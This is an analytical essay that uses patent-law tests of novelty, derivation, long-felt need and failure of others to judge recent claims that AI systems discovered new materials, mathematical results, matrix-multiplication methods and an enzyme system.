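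The correction narrows the disagreement, though perhaps by less than the figure of 36 out of 40 suggests. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered version of the target or a partly disordered one. By that standard, making the familiar magnesium-nickel mixture is a success. The critics' most common complaint was that the A-Lab had made the disordered versions, which chemists already knew. Confirming the 36 therefore addresses whether the robots made what they aimed for, but not whether the products were new. The critics and the team also still disagree about the quality of many of the fits.

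"New to the platform" is a sensible thing to test, but it needs its own kind of prior art. The claim is that the A-Lab could work out how to make something for which it had no recipe. A 1985 paper refutes that claim only if its contents reached the system. An entry in the training data does refute it, which is why Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ had to be dropped. This problem is called contamination, meaning that an AI model's training data contained a solution or much of it. Even without contamination the claim is modest, because 30 of the 36 compounds came from recipes proposed by the models trained on published syntheses, and those recipes worked more often when the target closely resembled a known material.

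According to Leeman and colleagues, three of the compounds that the A-Lab identified correctly were published after DeepMind copied the crystal database it used to predict new materials, but before the A-Lab paper came out. The models had not seen these compounds, so the A-Lab's success with them was a genuine rediscovery, but they were already known when the team called them new.

### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

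The same difficulty arose with Microsoft's MatterGen, the generative model that led the comparison by Negishi and Walsh. Zeni and colleagues introduced it in *Nature* in January 2025 and included one laboratory test. They used the model to generate materials with a target bulk modulus (a measure of resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators in Shenzhen made one of these materials, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the target.

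Later that year the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued in a preprint that the compound was not new. He identified it as Ta₁/₂Cr₁/₂O₂, an oxide first reported in 1972 in which tantalum and chromium randomly occupy the same set of positions. He also said it was in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the compound was new neither to science nor to the platform, which is a worse failure than most of the A-Lab's cases.

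Microsoft's researchers had considered disorder. Their original paper reported that the sample matched the predicted structure except that tantalum and chromium were mixed, and it introduced a method for recognising two ordered crystals as versions of the same disordered one. They still chose a disputed compound as their demonstration. The two formulas do differ. TaCr₂O₆ has two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, while the 1972 oxide has equal numbers. Anyone defending the compound's novelty has to show that the sample had the 2:1 ratio and that this ratio makes a distinct material, since chemists might equally regard it as another point on a known range of mixtures.

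The measured stiffness does not help show that the compound was new. The inventors in *Titanium Metals* were in the same position, having measured an unreported useful property of an alloy that was already known. Predicting the property can still be a success for the model. If Microsoft had presented the experiment only as a test of whether MatterGen can find materials with a requested stiffness, the 1972 paper would hardly have mattered, although the compound's presence in the training data would have.

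### Ten problems marked "open"

The October 2025 dispute over the Erdős problems was about what it means to list a problem as "open". A few days before Kevin Weil's announcement, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, praised GPT-5's literature search for finding that Problem 339, listed as open on Thomas Bloom's site, had been solved about twenty years earlier. Mark Sellke, also at OpenAI, then reported that he and Mehtaab Sawhney had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Weil described the ten as "previously unsolved". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

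A problem that one well-informed mathematician believes to be open may already have been settled in a journal he has not read. Under the rule in *In re Hall*, that published result counts as prior art, however obscure the journal. Bloom had never claimed that a problem listed as open had no published solution. The error came from treating a list entry as a finding about the whole literature.

Finding the ten papers was useful work. Some results sit in papers with unrelated titles, whose authors may not have known that Erdős had asked the question. Patent offices employ thousands of examiners to do this kind of search. This episode is the only one here in which the AI system made no error. GPT-5 had found the prior art, and a person described the search as a discovery.

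Contamination is a harder problem when a model writes out a proof itself. A language model has processed much of the mathematical literature, and it can reproduce an argument without naming its source, perhaps in different notation. If the old proof was public, the result was already known, whether or not the model had processed the paper. Prior exposure does affect what the success shows about the model, but outsiders can rarely check for it because companies do not publish their training data. Terence Tao and others who track AI work on the Erdős problems have therefore recorded separately the cases in which an AI system produced a full solution and somebody later found one in the literature.

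Problem 281 falls between the categories. It concerns sequences of whole numbers for which removing one remainder class for each number (for instance, all numbers that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5) leaves a set of density zero, whichever classes are removed. The problem asks whether some finite part of such a sequence must already leave only a tiny proportion, again for any choice of classes. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro, prompted by Neel Somani, produced a proof that the answer is yes. A contributor to Bloom's site then pointed out that the result follows quickly from two older theorems, one of which Erdős himself had published with Harold Davenport in 1936. Neither source contains the answer on its own, so in patent terms the solution is novel, and the remaining question is whether combining the two theorems was obvious. That is awkward to answer because Erdős posed the problem decades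 after helping to prove one of them.

### Forty-eight multiplications

In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite computer programs and an automatic evaluator keeps the ones that score best. A leading result in the white paper by Novikov and colleagues was a procedure that multiplies two 4×4 matrices (grids with four rows and four columns) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. They called it the "first improvement, after 56 years, over Strassen's algorithm in this setting".

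The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices needs 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries of the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating each 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks and using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

Readers soon objected that mathematicians had reached 48 before Strassen. Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that relies on the identity

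*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂.

The right side has three products and the left side has two, but *x*₁*x*₂ involves only the first matrix and *y*₁*y*₂ only the second, so one can calculate each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs two new products, making 32. There are also two reusable products for each of the four rows of the first matrix and two for each of the four columns of the second, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970. His method requires dividing by two, and Andreas Rosowski removed that requirement in 2019.

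All of these methods assume that the entries commute, meaning that *ab* equals *ba*. Multiplying out the right side of the identity gives *y*₂*x*₂ where the left side has *x*₂*y*₂, and *y*₂*y*₁ where the last term has *y*₁*y*₂, so the terms cancel only if order does not matter. Order does not matter for ordinary and complex numbers, but it does for matrices. Strassen's method never swaps the order, so one can apply it to blocks, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on. AlphaEvolve's procedure has the same property, but Winograd's and Waksman's do not.

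For large matrices the difference is considerable. Two 1,024×1,024 matrices take about 1,074 million multiplications by the schoolbook method and about 538 million by Winograd's. Repeated use of Strassen's method brings the number to 49⁵, about 282 million, and repeated use of a 48-multiplication method to 48⁵, about 255 million. (Methods that mathematicians have designed for enormous matrices grow more slowly still, but nobody uses them in practice.)

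So the critics were right about one reading of the claim and wrong about another. Suppose DeepMind had sought a patent on any method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Complex numbers commute, so Winograd's paper describes such a method and the claim fails, as the titanium claim did. Winograd, Waksman and Rosowski would not defeat a claim limited to methods that also work when the entries do not commute. That claim would still need another limit, because in 2022 DeepMind's own AlphaTensor found a non-commutative method with 47 multiplications. This method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which is useful to computer scientists but excludes ordinary numbers. The phrase "in this setting" has to cover both restrictions, and few readers of the announcement could have worked them out from a sentence about complex numbers. Specialists would have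 understood them, since the open problem in their field had always been the non-commutative one.

Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon improved on AlphaEvolve's result. In June 2025 they published a 48-multiplication method that doesn't use complex numbers, and explained that they had derived it by transforming AlphaEvolve's.

### Derivation and the Anthropic enzyme dispute

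Patent lawyers use "derivation" for cases where an applicant took the invention from somebody else. In independent rediscovery, two parties reach the same result separately. The two can look identical from outside, and the novelty test doesn't distinguish them. If the earlier result was public, the later claim fails in either case, and if it was secret, the later claim can be new in either case. Dumas and his colleagues acknowledged their source, but a dispute starts when the earlier party suspects a connection and the later one denies it.

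Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) credited the company's Claude model with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of the model searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20 candidates for people to read about. The system Anthropic announced comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, somewhat like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system used in gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claim to novelty covers only the neighbouring gene, the repeats and their occurrence together with the enzyme.

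Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had found the result first. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that he told the New York Times the team had studied these enzymes for four years and had used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a blog post that collects the press coverage, he also said they had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team has published none of this. In a CNN interview summarised in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" and said he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the systems on a private Claude account. He worried that Anthropic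 had used this material to train later models, but he does not accuse the company of taking it deliberately and says he cannot prove a connection.

Anthropic said in a statement that it is "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", its name for the enzyme and repeats. It also said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that Anthropic's molecular biology team has no access to them.

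The evidence produced so far supports the first part of that statement, which is about novelty. An unpublished draft on a private account is not prior art, however early its date. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "Many of us know about these systems", but what specialists know and have not published is hard to date or compare. Under the American rules in force until 2013, Mestre could have contested a patent by proving that he made the invention first, provided he had not abandoned or concealed it. Since then, the first inventor to file has generally prevailed.

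The rest of the statement is about derivation. A claimant in a US derivation case has to show that they conceived the invention earlier and communicated it to the other side. Dated drafts could establish Mestre's conception, but communication is much harder to prove. He typed his findings into a system that Anthropic runs, but they would have had to reach either the people who set up the search or the model that carried it out. Anthropic has denied both routes, and nobody outside the company can check the training data.

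The agents could also plausibly have reached the result without Mestre's drafts. The repeats are in the stored sequences, and the agents were looking for unusual features around this family of enzymes. Anthropic published one agent's remark that it could see "by eye" a row of repeats beside the gene. That fits an independent find but is weak evidence for it, since a model that had absorbed a hint in training might write the same sentence. Stronger evidence, in this case that the agents had drawn on the drafts, would be a mistake, an unusual grouping of genes or a private term that appears in both the drafts and the agents' reports and has no public source. One term to check for is "jumbotrons", his team's nickname for the enzymes.

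## Long-felt need: how long and how much the result was wanted

A result that appears in no earlier source may still have been easy to reach. Long-felt need is one kind of evidence that it wasn't. If practitioners had wanted the result for years and nothing had met the need, a court may infer that the result lay beyond ordinary skill. People reason the same way when they defend an AI result by noting that the problem had been open for eighty years, but they usually leave out the conditions that patent law attaches to this inference.

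### Three elements

Under section 716.04 of the USPTO's manual for examiners, *Long-Felt Need and Failure of Others*, an applicant who claims a long-felt need must show with objective evidence that practitioners recognised a persistent need, that nobody else had already met it, and that the invention meets it.

The applicants in *In re Gershon* (1967) failed to show a long-felt need because they had discovered the problem themselves, and others in the field apparently did not yet know about it. The court concluded that nobody could have long felt a need to solve "a problem of dubious existence".

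*Newell v. Kenney* (1988) concerned window shades that customers could fit at home without tools. The Federal Circuit accepted that there had once been a long-felt need for such a shade, but an earlier product, made of scored plastic that customers could tear to size, had already met it. The judges wrote that "once another supplied the key element, there was no long-felt need".

In *Iron Grip Barbell v. USA Sports* (2004), the patent covered a weight plate with three openings that served as handles. Earlier plates had one, two or four, perhaps because nobody had wanted three. The Federal Circuit held that the absence of a three-handled plate did not help the patent owner, because the passage of time is not evidence of nonobviousness without a long-felt need or failed attempts.

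Courts also count the wait only from the date when somebody had identified the problem and people were trying to solve it, whatever the date of the closest prior art (*Texas Instruments v. International Trade Commission*, 1993). European practice is similar. According to the European Patent Office's *Secondary indicia in the assessment of inventive step* (2019), a digest of its appeal boards' decisions, a long period of inactivity may count if an urgent need for improvement demonstrably existed during it. In case T 605/91, a board added that one skilled person noticing a need was not enough, and looked for various and repeated attempts to deal with the problem.

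### From wanting to difficulty

These rules protect a chain of reasoning:

1. Practitioners wanted the result for a known period.
2. Because they wanted it, competent people worked on it.
3. Those people had the knowledge that the solution uses.
4. They did not find it.
5. Therefore the solution was not obvious to a person of ordinary skill.

Proof that a problem is old and that people wanted the answer does not show that they worked on it. According to the examiners' manual, as quoted in a guide for applicants by the patent firm BlueIron (2024), a need may go unmet through lack of interest, or because nobody appreciated an invention's potential or marketability. In research, a problem may stay open because solving it would earn little credit, or because its reputation for difficulty deters people with careers to protect.

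The third step fails when a necessary tool becomes available late. If a problem dates from 1950 and its solution depends on a theorem from 2020, the first seventy years are not evidence of how hard the problem was to solve once the theorem existed. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Cook Chemical's sprayer when it disregarded every failure before Livingstone's patent.

Age may not even separate hard problems from easy ones. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* is a study of conjectures that its researchers collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The time from conjecture to proof closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. The fraction still open after *t* years was therefore roughly

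*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/100).

On such a curve, a conjecture has about a 7% chance of being solved in the next ten years (1 − 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.07), whether it is five years old or 150. If older open conjectures were generally harder, mathematicians would have solved them at a lower rate and the curve would have flattened. The researchers warn that various biases probably distort the data. An obvious one is that people forget conjectures that turned out not to matter, so the sample contains only problems that somebody kept wanting to solve.

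### Lists of open problems

Mathematicians keep unusually good records of what they want to know. They publish conjectures with names and dates, and Bloom's site adds a history of partial results to many of the Erdős problems. But a place on a list is weak evidence of need. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set AI agents on open problems, lists 57,410 of them. Tao (2026) points out that anybody can generate open problems, for example by asking for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, and that the vast majority are not worth attention because solving them would teach mathematicians nothing more. He argues that good problems are scarce and that mathematicians are now using them up.

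Bloom has made a related criticism of using his own list to test AI, which is that the problems vary hugely in importance, difficulty and how much people had worked on them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the obscure problems that AI systems solved had been forgotten until the website made them popular. If Erdős asked a question in 1965 and nobody then worked on it, the need for an answer seems sixty years old. Under the *Texas Instruments* rule, the need would date from when people began trying to solve the problem, which in some cases was after Bloom launched the site in 2023.

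Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes a blog post in which Bloom wondered whether modern techniques could clear up the more obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. He had hoped for something like this, so solving an obscure problem did meet a want, though a mild one that had produced little effort.

The *Newell* problem also arises on these lists. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained with a language model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved without help and that no person had solved before. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, so the site had listed the problem as open for years after the need for a solution was met.

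The evidence of long-felt need is better for the three famous problems that Bloom exempts from his criticism: Problem 90 (the unit distance conjecture of 1946) and Problems 146 and 183, both in graph theory. Mathematicians had proved partial results about each, so there is evidence that they worked on these problems as well as wanted them solved.

AI companies have also picked problems based only on how long they had gone without progress. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions or substantial progress on ten problems, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes as long-standing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's selection rule, that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Without evidence that people were trying during that decade, this is the same argument that failed in *Iron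 Grip*. Willison also notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

A record of need is most convincing when it predates the solution, because hindsight cannot then inflate the problem's importance. FrontierMath Erdős provides such a record. In August 2026, Bloom reviewed the 652 problems still open on his site and picked those he thought most difficult and interesting. He chose only problems whose solution, if a person had produced it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. This gave 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems, some of which have several parts.

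Bloom alone chose the 68 problems, and he calls the choice very personal. Seven of them, for instance, concern a favourite topic of his, Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which all the sums of two members are different. But most of the 68 had received a great deal of attention over several decades, and a critic can check this in the literature without trusting Bloom's taste. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, he roughly estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

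An AI system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The checking program ran on a separate, isolated copy of the software, required the exact trusted problem statement, and rejected any submission that redefined a term to make the statement trivial. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult about 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. This put it roughly in the position of patent law's imaginary practitioner, who has the existing literature available.

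A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, it solved five in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

Bloom's notes on the five solutions suggest that a problem can stay open for a long time and still have a simple solution. Problem 126 dates from the first joint paper by Erdős and Paul Turán, in 1934, and Astra found three different proofs, all elementary and reasonably short. Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices. Mathematicians had proved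 many special cases, and one survey called it "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

Astra's proof works by counting the same set of pairs in two ways. Each pair consists of an ordering of the vertices and a position *j* such that an edge joins the first vertex to the *j*th.

- Each vertex comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders and contributes one pair for every edge it has. With *m* edges, each touching two vertices, the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!.
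- An argument by induction shows that if the graph does not contain the tree, the total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!.

Hence 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!, and dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Graph theorists already knew how to count and use induction in 1962, so the problem did not have to wait for a new tool, and the special cases show that people were working on it. This is about as strong as evidence of long-felt need gets. Someone who judged the proof only by its length might call it routine. Courts admit evidence of long-felt need to prevent this hindsight error.

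Bloom thinks the proof of Problem 571 is the hardest of the five and expects it will take time to understand how it relates to the substantial earlier work.

According to the running list on Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Astra's five came before September, leaving twelve others. According to the list, an OpenAI release earlier in October solved many of the problems at once.

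### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems the model tried, and special cases for another 27% of the 372. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

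Some of these results had been wanted for a very long time. One paper is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, all the zeros that matter lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver at each edge that narrows higher up the strip. The paper excludes them from a quarter of the strip's width, an eighth on each side.

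Opinions of the paper's ideas were mixed. It introduces a new sieve, a method for sifting whole numbers, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. One commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues rated its originality "nothing much". The number theorist Frank Calegari called the paper's result a strong intermediate one that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models.

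In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a blog's collection of mathematicians' first responses, the topologist Roman Sauer describes finding his own work in OpenAI's release. One of his favourite tricks is to replace a curved space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The trick and two papers built on it appear in the solutions to two problems that he considers as far apart as they could be. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". The trick was prior art, and he is praising the recognition of where it would work.

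In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) reports general agreement that the results in the release range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, to claims that are wrong.

A new group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared this to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those identities. The sentence is hard to defend as a claim about the problems, since mathematicians had posed many of them in print.

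It is more plausible as a claim about the third element, whether the invention meets the need. Mathematicians often want to know why a conjecture is true, and they learn only that it is true from a proof that no person has understood. Aaronson expects the 372 results to become useful if and when mathematicians understand the ideas in them, and Bloom says that experts have not yet properly digested even Astra's five solutions. The patent cases on this element concern products, which either work or do not, whereas a Lean proof can settle a question and still leave much of the need unmet.

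### Prizes, rankings and mentions

Erdős offered prizes for answers to many of his questions, from $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult. The amounts are useful evidence because he set them before anyone knew the answers. But they reflect one person's opinion, which the European board in T 605/91 did not consider enough, and they combine how much he wanted an answer with how hard he expected the problem to be. Bloom used prizes only loosely in choosing his 68 problems, many of which had large prizes and many of which had none.

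Newer prizes can be even less informative about how much a result was wanted. *Open problems* (2026), the catalogue of the site Conjectures.io, lists the same $6,720 bounty for many problems. Problem 3, about evenly spaced sequences of numbers, has this bounty. Erdős offered $5,000 for it, and Bloom included it in his 68. Problem 17, about a special class of primes, has the same bounty, but Bloom did not include it.

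A second approach is to have AI models judge importance. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models from several companies compare problems two at a time, considering each problem's fame, its place in its field and the likely effect of a solution. Leech and colleagues count 90 of these 500 problems among the October proofs. The ranking covers far more of mathematics than any one expert could, but the need in patent law is one that practitioners recognised, and ProofAtlas says its ranking does not represent an expert consensus. This edition also has the same date as OpenAI's release, and OpenAI's models are among the judges.

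Counting mentions in the literature comes closer to the legal idea of long-felt need. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. In the previous six months, during the wave of AI results, mathematicians had resolved 32 of the 100 most-mentioned problems, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. At the half-life AI Impacts estimated, mathematicians would settle only about seven of 100 notable conjectures per decade.

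Mentions of an open problem are dated and come from many independent practitioners, and nobody can add old ones after a solution appears. But they measure how much people discuss a problem, not how often they try to solve it. A conjecture can collect thousands of mentions because other theorems assume it or because its name is easy to search for, while a problem that a small field badly wants to solve collects a few dozen.

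The measures can be set side by side:

| Collection of problems | Who judged their importance | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October set | OpenAI | about 234 of 4,000 (6%) |
| ProofAtlas top 500 | language models | 90 of 500 (18%), in the October release |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | the proposers and referees, in advance | 10 of 49 (20%), by autumn 2026 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom, in advance | 17 of 68 (25%), by 29 October |
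| djbinder's top 100 | mathematicians, by mentioning them | 32 of 100, in six months |

Here the most wanted problems were solved at least as often as the others, whereas they should have been solved last if need reliably led to effort and unsuccessful effort showed difficulty. The third collection, a separate benchmark from Epoch AI, allows a comparison within one set because its proposers and referees graded each problem's importance beforehand. According to Yang-Hui He, people and AI systems had solved six of 22 problems graded moderately interesting, two of 18 solid results, one of six major advances and one of three breakthroughs. That is 20% of the two lower grades together and 22% of the two higher ones, though one more solution in either group would change the comparison noticeably.

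Unequal effort explains at least part of the pattern. The rows cover different periods and different solvers, and famous problems attract more computing and more people. The October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, but OpenAI said that its zeta-function result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computing. The success rates therefore show that a problem's importance is a poor guide to how long it will stay unsolved once someone makes a determined attempt, not that famous problems were easy. A claimant who relies on need should also give evidence of work on the problem.

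Evidence of long-felt need may become harder to find. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because AI now does. If others do the same, the years a problem stays open after 2026 will reflect less human work than the years before.

### What records need in materials science

Materials scientists have nothing like Bloom's site. The closest in size are databases of predicted compounds, such as the "theoretical" entries in the Materials Project that supplied the A-Lab's targets, but an entry means only that somebody calculated a structure. As with the digits of pi, the supply is almost unlimited and nobody is waiting for most of it. Making these compounds may have been a sound test of the A-Lab's robots, but it met no recorded need for them.

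Needs in this field usually concern properties, and the best records of them come from governments and industry. Since the early 2000s, the United States Department of Energy has published targets for storing hydrogen in cars, including an eventual target for hydrogen to make up 6.5% of the storage system's weight. European Union law has restricted lead in electronic equipment since 2006 but exempts certain ceramics that turn pressure into voltage. Regulators have kept renewing that exemption because manufacturers lacked an adequate substitute. Each renewal is dated evidence that many practitioners recognised the need and that nobody had met it.

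Microsoft's demonstration of MatterGen had no such record. The researchers set the target stiffness themselves, and common ceramics such as alumina already exceed it. A lead-free ceramic designed by an AI system would have a much better claim to meeting a long-felt need. It would have to match lead-based ceramics in strength of response, working temperature and durability all at once, and a calculated value for one of these properties would not be enough.

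## Failure of others: who had tried and why they failed

The failure of others can be evidence that competent people worked on a problem. Failed attempts usually have dates, budgets and participants whom a court can question about what went wrong.

### One failed drug

For decades patients took the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine as a tablet several times a day, and many skipped doses. Cephalon sold Amrix, a capsule that releases the drug slowly. Mylan and Par, which planned generic versions, argued that the patents on it were obvious because the capsule gave much the same blood levels as the tablets. A trial judge agreed, but the Federal Circuit reversed the ruling in *In re Cyclobenzaprine Hydrochloride Extended Release Capsule Patent Litigation* (2012), also known as *Eurand v. Mylan*. Nobody knew how the drug's level in the blood related to its effect, so matching the tablets' blood levels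 gave no assurance that a slow-release capsule would work.

Cephalon could also point to a rival's failure. In the late 1990s ALZA, a drug-delivery company, modelled how the drug's level in the blood rises after each tablet and falls before the next. It aimed for a steady level between those peaks and valleys, hoping to keep the drug effective and avoid side effects. Clinical trials showed that the product did not work, and ALZA lost $10 million. Cephalon's capsule instead let the level rise above the tablets' peaks and fall below their valleys. Samuel Saks, a former ALZA vice-president, testified that its success surprised him because he would have expected the lower minimum to weaken the drug.

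The trial judge had disregarded ALZA because it also wanted fewer side effects, which Cephalon's patents did not cover. Under *Symbol Technologies v. Opticon* (1991), a failure counts only if those who failed were working on the problem the patent claims to solve. The appeals court held that ALZA and Cephalon shared the central goal of a product that worked, and that ALZA's extra goal did not matter. It called evidence of others' failure a "simulated laboratory test" of whether a skilled person would have found the solution obvious, a phrase from a 1964 article that *Graham* had also cited. Cephalon said that Merck and Schering-Plough had failed too, but the court found that evidence weak.

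Others must also have tried to solve the problem. The examiners' manual, in *Long-Felt Need and Failure of Others*, cites a 1983 case about orthopaedic equipment that let hospitals keep smaller inventories. The benefit was real, but there was no evidence that others had tried and failed to achieve it.

The court in *Cyclobenzaprine* used a single failed attempt twice, as a failure of others and as support for a long-felt need. The article *In Cyclobenzaprine, an Objective Failure to Reach a Long-Felt Need* accuses courts of spinning "mountains from evidentiary molehills" in this way.

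### Rivals as a natural experiment

In a 1988 article on the economics of patent standards, the legal scholar Robert Merges ranked the failure of others above most other secondary considerations. According to a summary of his case on the patent-law blog Written Description (2013), a court relying on a documented failure does not have to reason backward, as it does with commercial success. Merges called such evidence "an analytically rigorous foundation for determining nonobviousness", provided that the people who failed had the same goal.

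The reasoning resembles a natural experiment, in which events happen to create the comparison a researcher would have designed. Several firms start with the same published knowledge, hire people with similar training and pursue the same target. The number that succeed directly measures how easily a competent person reaches the result. The judge can therefore rely on the attempts of real skilled people rather than having to imagine how a person of ordinary skill would have fared.

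### How much a failure is worth

Suppose *n* people tried independently to solve a problem, and all of them failed. There are two explanations to compare:

- A routine solution existed, and each attempt had a chance *p* of finding it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.
- The solution required a new idea that such attempts were very unlikely to produce. In that case failure was nearly certain, with a probability close to 1.

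Dividing one probability by the other gives the weight of the evidence for "a new idea was required":

1 / (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance *p* that an attempt finds a routine solution | 1 failure | 5 failures | 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.1 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 32 | about 1 million |

These figures multiply a person's prior odds. Suppose someone first thought there was a one in five chance that a problem needed a new idea, which is odds of 1 to 4. With *p* = 0.2, five failures raise that chance to about 43%, and twenty raise it to about 96%.

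The value of *p* depends on who tried and how hard. If ALZA, with its experience and its $10 million, had a 70% chance of finding a routine solution, its single failure has a weight of 3.3, a little more than the combined weight of five failures at *p* = 0.2. Amateurs who spend an evening on a problem may have a *p* so small that hundreds of their failures provide little evidence. For anyone who was not looking for the result, *p* is zero and the failure provides no evidence.

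The formula also assumes independence. If twenty teams used only four approaches, and teams with the same approach tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to four attempts (2.4) than to twenty (87). A whole field may even share one mistaken assumption. Let *s* be the chance that such an assumption hid a routine solution from everybody. The weight of *n* failures is then

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)^*n*),

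which can never exceed 1/*s*. With *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, twenty failures have a weight of about 9, and a million failures would only bring it to 10.

As with long-felt need, failures from before a necessary tool existed are weak evidence that an invention was nonobvious. *Federal Circuit's Obviousness Test For New Pharmaceutical Compounds* (Rogers, 2014) quotes the legal scholar John Duffy, who adds that demand for the invention may also be new. Duffy concludes that if neither the components nor the demand had changed for a long time, the invention was "almost certainly nonobvious". He does not discuss shared mistakes, which turn out to be the main difficulty in mathematics.

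### The unit distance conjecture

How many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős rescaled a grid so that a well-chosen longer distance became the unit, which gave *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *C*. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the exponent always approaches 1 as *n* grows. The best upper bound, a constant times *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984.

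On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter proof and individual comments from nine mathematicians outside the company.

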